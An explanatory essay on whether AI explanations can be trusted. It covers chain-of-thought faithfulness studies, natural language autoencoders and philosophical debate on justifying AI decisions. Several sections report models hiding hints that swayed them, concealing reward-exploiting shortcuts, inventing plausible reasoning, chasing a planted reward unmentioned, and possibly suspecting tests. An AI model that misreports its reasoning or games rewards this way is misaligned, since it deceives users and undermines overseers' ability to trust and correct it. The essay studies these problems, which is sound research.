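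In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used its AI research system to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about quantum computers. The theorem implies that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question about a body of data can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has certified it. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it.

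The experts' understanding added little to the certainty that the theorem is true. Lean checks every step, including steps that a human reader might skip because they look obvious or because the reader is tired. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but an expert can do that by understanding only the statement and its definitions, not the proof.

A certificate does not enable its reader to answer further questions about the theorem. The theorem is about most random inputs, and someone who understands the proof can say where it uses that restriction and what would go wrong without it. They can also judge whether the same idea might solve a related problem, look for a shorter proof, or teach the argument to a student. Páez's test of understanding is whether a person can use what they know in new situations, and it applies to a theorem as well as to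 a refused loan. By that test, a reader who has only the certificate knows that the theorem is true but does not understand why.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that solved problems are only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Their complaint is about the aims of a discipline, and not everyone who uses a theorem shares those aims. For example, an engineer who needs to know whether a quantum computer could speed up a certain task may be content with the certificate.

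The Aaronson-Ambainis proof slightly supports Explanatory Optimism, because a machine found an argument that people had failed to find for years, and people could then follow it. But it is weak evidence about what goes on inside neural networks. Experts had an unusually strong motive to work through this proof, and a proof in Lean is built from definitions that people wrote, whereas researchers who want to explain a neural network first have to discover the definitions it uses.

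## Can a model's own account of its reasoning be trusted as an explanation?

Researchers who study a neural network from outside have to discover its concepts, but anyone can ask a language model to explain its own answer. This self-explanation is already in words, it can describe how several facts worked together, and the reader can ask follow-up questions. The alternatives are harder to use. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that feature attribution takes a great deal of computation for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that only people with advanced expertise can follow a mechanistic account.

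Training gives little reason to believe these self-explanations, though. It rewards a language model for predicting text and, later, for giving answers that are correct or that people like, but it seldom checks whether the model's account of how it reached an answer is true. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model writes its explanation by the same process as any other text, without separate access to the computation behind the answer.

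The timing of the model's account also matters. A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, so this reasoning can help produce the answer, while an explanation written afterward cannot. *Reasoning models* learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards high-scoring outputs.

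### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted hints in prompts to language models. Some prompts attributed an answer to an expert, and in others the correct answers to the worked examples followed a positional pattern. The hints swayed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Similarly, a manager's note in a loan file could sway a model towards refusing the loan while the model wrote only about the missed payment.

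In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off a model's chain of thought after each sentence and made the model answer at once. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning, and in one problem this did affect the answer. In that problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those people own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2 per cent of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model got 6 per cent instead and chose 4.67 per cent because 6 was not among the options.

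Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model may rely on its reasoning more when it cannot answer well without it. The model's answers depended most on its reasoning in algebra problems, where a chain of thought raised accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent. On the easiest science questions, it was right 96 per cent of the time with or without a chain of thought. One exception to the pattern was a set of logic puzzles, where the answers depended on the reasoning second most but accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

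If the answer stays the same after these cuts, the written reasoning could still be true, since the model might take the same steps internally. But the unchanged answer removes the main reason for believing the written steps, which is that the model needed them to reach its answer.

These experiments used models that are now old. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that reasoning models are more faithful than models without reasoning training, but far from perfectly so. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, so greater length does not indicate faithfulness. When reinforcement learning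 taught models to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought acknowledged this less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young tested 12 reasoning models with public parameters on the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which they acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. These figures are rough, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

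Young also searched for keywords and found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6 per cent of the final replies did. Young infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. A simpler explanation may be that the replies are short and omit most of the reasoning, including the hint. Either way, a loan applicant who saw only the reply would usually not learn about the manager's note.

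Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less trustworthy. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google reports that it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during one training run. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

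Researchers have also compared a model's written reasoning with its internal computation. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites cases from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the model made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given. Researchers could see this in the graph of the model's features but not in the text it wrote.

### Predicting the model's next answer

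A hint test can catch a false or incomplete explanation, but it gives no credit for what an explanation gets right. It also works only on models that a hint can sway, and newer models resist hints better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether a self-explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The test has four steps:

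1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a counterfactual, here a real case from the same collection of data that differs in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and guesses how the first model will answer the counterfactual. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
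4. The first model answers the counterfactual, which shows whether each guess was right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The lending model illustrates the formula. Six possible applicants differ from the refused applicant in one or two of the three facts, and the model refuses four of them. A predictor who knows only about the original refusal might guess that all six will be refused, and would be right about four. Suppose the lender says, "We refused you because of your missed payment." A predictor who believed this would expect the model to refuse exactly the applicants who have missed a payment, and would be right about five. The gain is (5/6 − 4/6) ÷ (1 − 4/6) = 0.5.

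| Explanation of the refusal | Correct guesses | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 of 6 | |
| The missed payment | 5 of 6 | 0.5 |
| The missed payment, and separately the low income and short address history together | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| The low income | 3 of 6 | −0.5 |

The last explanation has a negative gain because the predictor would have done better without it.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of questions and counterfactuals, 1,000 from each of seven collections covering heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five models, some also among the 18, served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results.

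Every model's explanations helped the predictors. The gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Raw accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The gain also varied by subject, from 6.0 per cent on the moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent on diabetes. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

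Some of the shortfall is due to chance, since a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. The researchers estimated that, given this randomness, the highest possible gain was 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6, and 91.0 per cent for Gemma-3-27B, which scored 34.9. Most of the shortfall therefore has another cause.

### A principle that the model did not keep

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong guess. About 5 to 15 per cent of explanations did so. The rate was 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

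In one traffic dilemma, for example, four men die if a car continues straight, and four women die if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

Neither choice would look suspicious alone, because the stated principle doesn't involve gender and would be a respectable reason for continuing. The problem appears only when the two answers are compared. The difference between them might have been due to chance, as the researchers recorded one answer per question, but Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

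On the income questions, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changes in sex, race or age did not. These results don't support the suspicion that models generally hide their use of gender or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features that mattered to the task.

### Does a model know itself better than other models do?

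A self-explanation might help a predictor simply because it is sensible, even if it contains no special information about the model that produced it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gain for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanations | Other families' explanations |
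| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than those from other models in every family, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage could come from a model reading its own chain of thought, but the Gemma models, which don't write one, had an advantage too. These results count against the strong claim that an outsider could have supplied everything in a self-explanation.

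However, the outsiders' explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the predictive value therefore came from reasons that any capable model could generate for why someone might give that answer. The rest need not come from a model inspecting its own computation. If training has led a model to treat education as important for income, the model will probably mention education in its explanations and also rely on it in its next answer. The explanation would then reflect the model's general tendencies without reporting the steps behind this particular output.

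### What a successful prediction leaves open

A failed prediction is good evidence that an explanation is false or leaves out something important, provided the model answers consistently and the predictor has understood the explanation. A prediction can also fail because the predictor lacks other knowledge. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor also needs to know the weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues keep their counterfactuals close to the original question to avoid this problem.

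A successful prediction supports the explanation as an account of the model's behaviour, but not of its internal steps. For example, Claude's false claim that it carried the 1 would score well on prediction.

Predicting behaviour is not enough for someone who worries that a model is concealing its aims. The gain is also an average, so it doesn't show that any one explanation is accurate. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested had no clear incentive to mislead.

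### Translating activations into sentences

Another approach is to bypass the model's ordinary replies and translate its activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which works as follows:

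1. The researchers run the original model on a text and record its activation, *h*, at one point in the text and one layer of the network.
2. The verbalizer receives *h* in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, which contains only the layers up to the one that produced *h*, reads the description and outputs its own version of the activation, *ĥ*.
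4. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ* smaller. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that let the reconstructor get closer to *h*.

The measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*:

1 − (average squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*) ÷ (average squared distance between *h* and the mean activation)

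Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean activation scores 0.

This procedure doesn't require the text to be readable, and without preparation the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. This preparation brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The main training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that kept the verbalizer's writing close to its initial style.

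The descriptions have proved useful as clues. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the user's first language were Russian. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

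But many of the descriptions' details are wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, from the summer 2026 cohort of the MATS research programme, reports that the NLA for Opus 4.6 was 64 per cent accurate on claims about a text's theme, 28 per cent on claims about named people and things, and 24 per cent on details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes, especially ones that recur at several points in a text.

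### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem goes beyond wrong details, because reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it is correct about what the activation does. They imagine a description with two claims, that the activation occurs with apologetic words such as "unfortunately" and that it represents a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If so, deleting the second, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

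Two experiments support the idea that reconstruction can succeed even when the explanation is false. The MATS researchers prepared one NLA for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. After training, it scored 0.68 on reconstruction, against 0.70 for an NLA with normal preparation, although a judge rated 99.3 per cent of its claims about the text as false. Only 7.6 per cent of the normal NLA's claims were rated true. Most of the useful information seems to come from the final paragraph of the explanation, which usually quotes the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained on that paragraph alone scored 0.67.

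In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one claim at a time in descriptions from another NLA, this one for a Qwen model. Only about 2 per cent of the changes to specific claims detectably worsened the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, because the test often missed information that the activation was known to contain. The reconstruction remained accurate when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions but became much worse when he removed the content words, so it seems to depend more on the general subject than on the specific facts.

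Both experiments concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, whereas Šekrst and Geld focus mainly on claims about what an activation does. If reconstruction doesn't ensure that the easily checked claims are true, there is even less reason to rely on it for claims about activations. Reconstruction is somewhat sensitive to truth, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed it more than deleting false ones. But the effect was noisy, and Šekrst and Geld reply that it may reflect how close the claims are to the subject, since false claims on a related subject also mattered more than unrelated ones.

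### What the steering experiments add

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends with "grab it", and Claude ended the second with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to mention a mouse, a house and cheese instead of a rabbit, a habit and carrots. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's original activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house". By the researchers' estimate, this steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

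The edited description contained the word "mouse", so steering might just have made the model more likely to write it. Another experiment avoids this weakness. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number but included a note in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. The edit did not add a request for odd numbers, so the activation seems to carry information about the reward that affects the choice.

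Šekrst and Geld accept that these activations influence the outputs, but deny that this shows the whole description is true, for instance that the model "believes" even numbers earn a reward. The activations might instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and steering would have the same effect. They also stress that the evidence came from intervening on the model, as in the Dallas experiment, not from the reconstruction score.

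Šekrst and Geld are right about the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means, largely agree. They warn that the verbalizer can infer things that the activation doesn't contain, that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced which claim, and that some information may be impossible to put into words. They also report that the experiment with odd numbers is sensitive to small changes and did not work on the public version of Claude. But Šekrst and Geld's point about "belief" matters less for many practical purposes. An engineer who wants to know whether a note about rewards affected the output has a useful answer whether or not the state that carried the information is called a belief.

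The disagreement matters most when there is nothing else to check the descriptions against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested, even if it doesn't say so. The descriptions mentioned testing more often when the researchers used real test scenarios or steered the model towards such suspicions, and less often when they made the scenarios more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that merely registered an artificial-looking prompt would follow the same pattern. The results show that the descriptions track something related to testing, but not that the model suspects a test.

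Šekrst and Geld propose a way to check claims about what an activation does. A researcher edits the claim, then runs the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. If the results are the same, the score doesn't support the claim, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If they differ, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as it should if the claim is true.

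Newer versions of the method make fewer errors. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) added a short final stage of training in which a language model rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate, but using the same rewards throughout training made the descriptions vague. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) limited the growth of false claims by asking which range of activations fits a description, instead of reconstructing a single activation.

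Neither change directly tests what an activation does. Bazzani and Mossing tried to use NLAs to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, but their improvements made no difference on this task. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues that tested whether several ways of reading activations, including NLAs, helped an observer predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The observer did just as well with only the transcript. Access to the activations has therefore not yet given NLAs an advantage by the standard that Mayne and colleagues applied to ordinary self-explanations.

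### How well people explain themselves

People have similar difficulty explaining their own reasoning. Šekrst and Geld review the psychological research, beginning with Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people may rely on the situation and on general beliefs about how such decisions are made. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that this evidence compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, and that such a comparison can't show what any one person had access to.

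If Nisbett and Wilson are right, an observer with the same general beliefs should often explain a person's choice about as well as that person does. Mayne and colleagues found something similar in language models, where outsiders' explanations were nearly as useful as the models' own.

In a *choice blindness* experiment in 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Many people didn't notice the swap and explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences in wording between these explanations and those of real choices, so a reader could hardly have told them apart.

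Rebouillat and colleagues found in 2021 that people's reports about their choices drew on both internal evidence and outside feedback, so people don't seem to invent all their reasons. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak.

Ericsson and Simon defended verbal reports of what people are attending to at that moment. Someone solving an arithmetic problem can often report the number they are about to carry, but explaining why they chose a method takes further inference, which can go wrong. Fox and colleagues (2011) analyzed 94 studies and found that simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on people's accuracy, whereas having to describe or explain their thinking changed their performance.

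A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, while an explanation given after the answer resembles a later justification. This is some reason to prefer the chain of thought, but only to the extent that the answer depends on it, which Lanham and colleagues showed can vary greatly from task to task. Šekrst and Geld also caution that Ericsson and Simon's framework does not transfer directly to NLAs, because a verbalizer interprets a stored activation after the computation that produced it has finished.

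Johansson and colleagues could catch the false explanations because they had recorded which face each person chose. A lender can check a language model's explanations in a similar way. If the model attributes a refusal to the missed payment alone, the lender can remove the missed payment from the application, run it again several times, and see whether the refusals stop.

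## If a result can be shown to be right, does it matter how the model reached it?

Suppose the lender runs that test and the refusals continue, so the model's account of its decision was false. The lender might reply that this doesn't matter, because its records show that people in the applicant's position rarely repay, so the refusal was right and the applicant has a good reason for it. Several philosophers defend a version of this reply. They think an outcome explanation can give people most of what they want from a process explanation.

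### Reasons that move people and reasons that justify

Their defence begins with a distinction from the philosophy of action. A *motivating reason* is what led someone to act. A *justifying reason*, or "normative" reason, counts in favour of an action whether or not anyone acted on it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of John, who suspects he has a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because the donation service will test it and tell him the result. This explains what John did but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

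An outcome explanation gives reasons that justify the output, which can be done without examining the model's internal workings. A process explanation describes what led the model to its output, the closest thing a model has to a motive. Babic and colleagues argue that methods such as LIME are meant to provide this but don't, because they fit a simpler model afterwards and describe how that one works. *Understanding idealization and explainable AI* defends these simpler models much as Páez does, by comparing them to the idealised models used in science.

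### A system that argues for its answers

In 2026, Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu went further, arguing that explaining why a decision is correct serves fairness, planning, trust and people's ability to challenge decisions at least as well as explaining how an algorithm computed it. If they are right, those purposes don't require an explanation of the computation.

A hypothetical system called "Justifiable AI" has two parts. A black box makes a recommendation, and a second model, trained on the subject matter and on moral philosophy, writes an argument that the recommendation is correct. The argument doesn't have to match how the black box reached its answer, but it has to do more than show that the black box is reliable. At a parole hearing, for example, it isn't enough to show that a psychiatrist is very good at predicting who will reoffend, because a prisoner who is denied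 parole wants to know what makes them dangerous.

In their main example, Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably spoil his appetite and cause mouth ulcers. Dave comes from a culture centred on food and sees little point in living if he can't enjoy it with his community. Susan, his doctor, leans towards chemotherapy because she has overlooked this. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group, which correlates in the data with the relevant preferences and side effects. If Dave learned only that his ethnicity had influenced the advice, he might reject it and choose the wrong treatment. A justification would show what Susan had missed.

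Muralidharan and Savulescu think such cases are typical, because models usually rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the facts that make a decision correct. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues described an algorithm that allocated health-care resources using each patient's expected medical costs as a proxy for medical need. Its cost estimates were accurate, but it underestimated Black patients' need because they were much sicker than white patients with the same costs.

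Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that someone could know exactly how this algorithm calculated costs without knowing whether its allocations were right. That depends on what should determine who gets care. If it is need, the algorithm treated Black patients wrongly, but if it is how much patients would benefit, expected cost might conceivably be a good proxy.

They are right about this, but the case doesn't show that we can ignore how a model reaches its result. A second model asked to justify one patient's low priority could have cited a true and relevant fact, such as the patient's stable condition, without mentioning costs. People had to know that the algorithm predicted costs to see what was wrong with it and how to fix it.

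But they didn't need to know every step of the calculation. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) propose that the makers of a system disclose its goal, how they translated that goal into something measurable, and how well the system performs. In Obermeyer's case, this kind of disclosure would have revealed the fault, which was using cost to measure need.

### Is a good track record enough?

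Juan Durán holds that people don't need reasons to be justified in believing an algorithm's output, as long as the algorithm is reliable enough. Holm (2023) calls the medical version of this position the Validation View, under which doctors may use an opaque system if it has passed established tests of safety and reliability. Holm defends the opposing Explanation View, which requires that doctors have access to an explanation of why the system produced its output.

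Medicine is a good precedent for relying on a track record. Babic and colleagues observe that doctors have trusted paracetamol for decades, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Doctors trust it because of trials and the institutions that oversee them.

Muralidharan and Savulescu consider a choice between System A, which is right 99 per cent of the time but gives no reasons, and System B, which is right 80 per cent of the time and gives arguments for its answers. They argue that when the two disagree, which one to believe depends on the content of B's argument, even though A seems the obvious choice, because A might be wrong in this case.

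Suppose each question has two possible answers and the systems make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 questions, A will be right and B wrong about 198 times, and B will be right and A wrong about 8 times. When they disagree, then, the chance that A is right is 96 per cent before anyone reads B's argument. A reader who accepts that argument should favour B only if readers are at least 25 times as likely to accept B's argument when B is right as when B is wrong. The top row of the table uses the acceptance rates of people who read one-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' exam experiment, and the other rates are invented.

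| Reader | Accepts B's argument when B is right | Accepts B's argument when B is wrong | Chance that B is right if the reader accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone with little knowledge of the subject | 75% | 58% | 5% |
| A careful expert | 95% | 20% | 16% |
| Someone who can check the decisive fact | 95% | 2% | 66% |

Muralidharan and Savulescu are therefore right about some arguments. If B's argument is that the patient is allergic to the drug A recommends, and the doctor finds the allergy in the patient's records, A's track record no longer matters. But an argument that merely sounds convincing should almost never outweigh A's track record, even if the reader is an expert. Muralidharan and Savulescu also note that one system could be both reliable and able to give reasons, so in practice people may not have to choose between the two.

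They are less convincing about Susan. They say that if she knows only that the AI is more reliable than she is, and can find no mistake in her own reasoning, she has no guidance about whether to defer to it. But the same arithmetic applies to her. If she is right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 99 per cent, she should usually defer, even without knowing where she went wrong. She still doesn't understand the advice, though, and she would need that understanding to discuss it with Dave.

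The larger weakness of the reliability view is that a system is always reliable at a particular task, which may not be the one that matters. Obermeyer's algorithm was good at predicting costs. The AI in Dave's case is designed to maximise quality-adjusted years of life, and a good record at that would not show that its advice suited Dave's priorities.

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, raise a different problem. They assume that someone knows something only if their belief is *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have been false. They argue that a doctor's belief in an opaque system's diagnosis could easily have been false from the doctor's perspective, even if the doctor has evidence that the system is reliable. On their view, a doctor whose belief is true has been lucky and doesn't know that the diagnosis is right.

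A model might recognise a disease by a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. Today's diagnosis is correct, but it would have been wrong with a new scanner, and tests at that hospital would not have revealed this. A justification helps if the doctor can check it. Once the doctor has seen the tumour on the scan, the doctor's belief in the diagnosis no longer depends on the model. When the doctor can't check the justification, finding out what the model responds to is one of the few ways left to tell a sound diagnosis from a lucky one. Someone who thinks reliability is enough could answer that people often act sensibly without knowledge in this strict sense, as when they take paracetamol.

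Loi and colleagues argue that if a model serves a justifiable goal to a justifiable degree, and an institution uses it consistently, all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. This explains why a lender need not apologise for every refusal of someone who would have repaid. But it is a poor answer to an applicant whose file contains another customer's missed payment, an error the lender could correct.

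### Good arguments for bad decisions

Justifiable AI would produce an argument for every recommendation, including the wrong ones, and experiments have shown that language models can make wrong answers more convincing. Muralidharan and Savulescu offer three replies to this objection.

A genuine justification has force even if people can't tell it from a bogus one, but that doesn't help an applicant who has received a letter and must decide whether to believe it.

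They also say that developers can make the black box more reliable, so fewer of its recommendations need a bogus justification. But then the reliability, rather than the justification, protects the reader. If people accept good and bad arguments equally often, the arguments add nothing, and Durán was right that people have only a track record to judge by.

Their most promising reply is that people are better at finding mistakes in someone else's justification than at producing a sound one themselves, which is why scientists use peer review. This may well hold for Susan, who knows both medicine and Dave. It is less likely to hold for a loan applicant, who usually doesn't know lending the way peer reviewers know their field.

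Muralidharan and Savulescu add that any attempt to justify an unjustifiable decision must contain some mistake of fact or reasoning, which an expert can look for. But a decision can turn out wrong without any such mistake. It may be true that most borrowers with the applicant's three facts defaulted, and reasonable to infer that this applicant would too, yet the applicant might have repaid. An argument can also mislead by omission. If it leaves out the applicant's new job, only a reader who already knows about the job will notice.

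Babic, Savulescu and their colleagues think that people, not machines, should generally write the justifications, at least for now. They argue that the facts a model trains on can't determine which ethical principle to adopt, and that majority opinion can't either, since slavery was wrong however many people supported it. They accept that individual justifications would make no sense for some systems, such as those for high-speed share trading. For moderately important decisions, they suggest something like a court of appeal, where people could apply for a justification but wouldn't receive one automatically.

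### The comparison with human decisions

People explain their decisions every day without knowing how their brains produced them, as Cappelen and Dever (2021) point out in *Making AI Intelligible*. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that someone who asks a person or a language model "why did you say that?" usually wants a justification, not a record of neural activity. Babic and colleagues note that a parent who asks a child why they threw a rock at a window doesn't want to hear how the child's arm moved.

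Zerilli develops the comparison using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. For example, someone who assumes that a chess program knows the rules and wants to win can rank the legal moves and expect it to choose one of the best few. Working through the program's code would give a more accurate prediction but take far longer. Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, as long as it is brief and predicts the system's behaviour.

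Zerilli gives the example of a model that distinguished wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the photograph. The explanation "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" is enough to reject the model's reason. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) suggests that the demand for explanations may even be a reason to build systems that people can understand in terms of beliefs and goals.

Zerilli's position differs from Muralidharan and Savulescu's, although both compare models with people. The belief about snow is a simplified description of what the model did. A justification that cited the animal's jaw and legs might correctly show that it was a wolf but would hide the fault. The comparison with people is a good reason not to demand every calculation, but it doesn't justify accepting an account unrelated to the model's behaviour.

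People's real motives sometimes matter too. Babic and colleagues compare justifications to appeals in American courts, where the appeal judge assesses the trial judge's stated reasons and doesn't look for hidden motives. But they concede that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. A bribed judge can write an excellent opinion, so the stated reasons aren't always enough to assess a decision.

Some philosophers point out that people who give a reason often adjust their later conduct to fit it. A council that bans tall buildings to protect its parks will find it awkward to approve a tower next to a park. Justifiable AI differs from people in this way too, because the second model's arguments have no effect on the black box, which will go on making recommendations as before.

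Zerilli also assumed that machine learning systems are too simple to have deceptive motives, so their "reasons" should be at least as good a guide to their behaviour as people's reasons are to theirs. Zerilli was writing about models trained to reproduce labelled examples, and the assumption is unsafe for language models. Their written reasoning can omit hints that changed their answers, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's usually did.

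### Who is responsible for the decision?

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel and colleagues ask who is to blame when a system discriminates. In their example, a fully automated hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last, perhaps because of her race and sex. If nobody could have foreseen this, there may be no one to hold responsible. They therefore want a person, such as the hiring manager Herbert, to make the decision. They argue that he can be responsible for it only if he has an explanation of the system's recommendation. They favour *reason explanations*, which present the recommendation as if the system had acted for reasons.

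A justification could leave Herbert worse informed. Suppose the justification is that April has managed smaller teams than the other candidates. This may be true and relevant, and Herbert may approve the ranking in good faith without learning that April's race determined it.

*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that a reason explanation assumes a decision-maker with recognisable beliefs and concerns, which black-box models lack. Users who receive such explanations may expect too much of the system and rely on it too heavily, so the paper recommends causal explanations instead. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, argue that it can be appropriate to explain a system's outputs by the system's own reasons. Herbert doesn't need to take a side, because a causal explanation that April would have ranked higher if she were white gives him the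 information he needs.

Muralidharan and Savulescu can answer that what matters is whether Herbert's own reasons are good, because Herbert makes the decision. But they restrict their argument to systems whose recommendations a person may accept or reject, so it doesn't cover a lender that refuses loans automatically. In that case nobody acts on the justification, and the model's grounds are the lender's only grounds for the decision.

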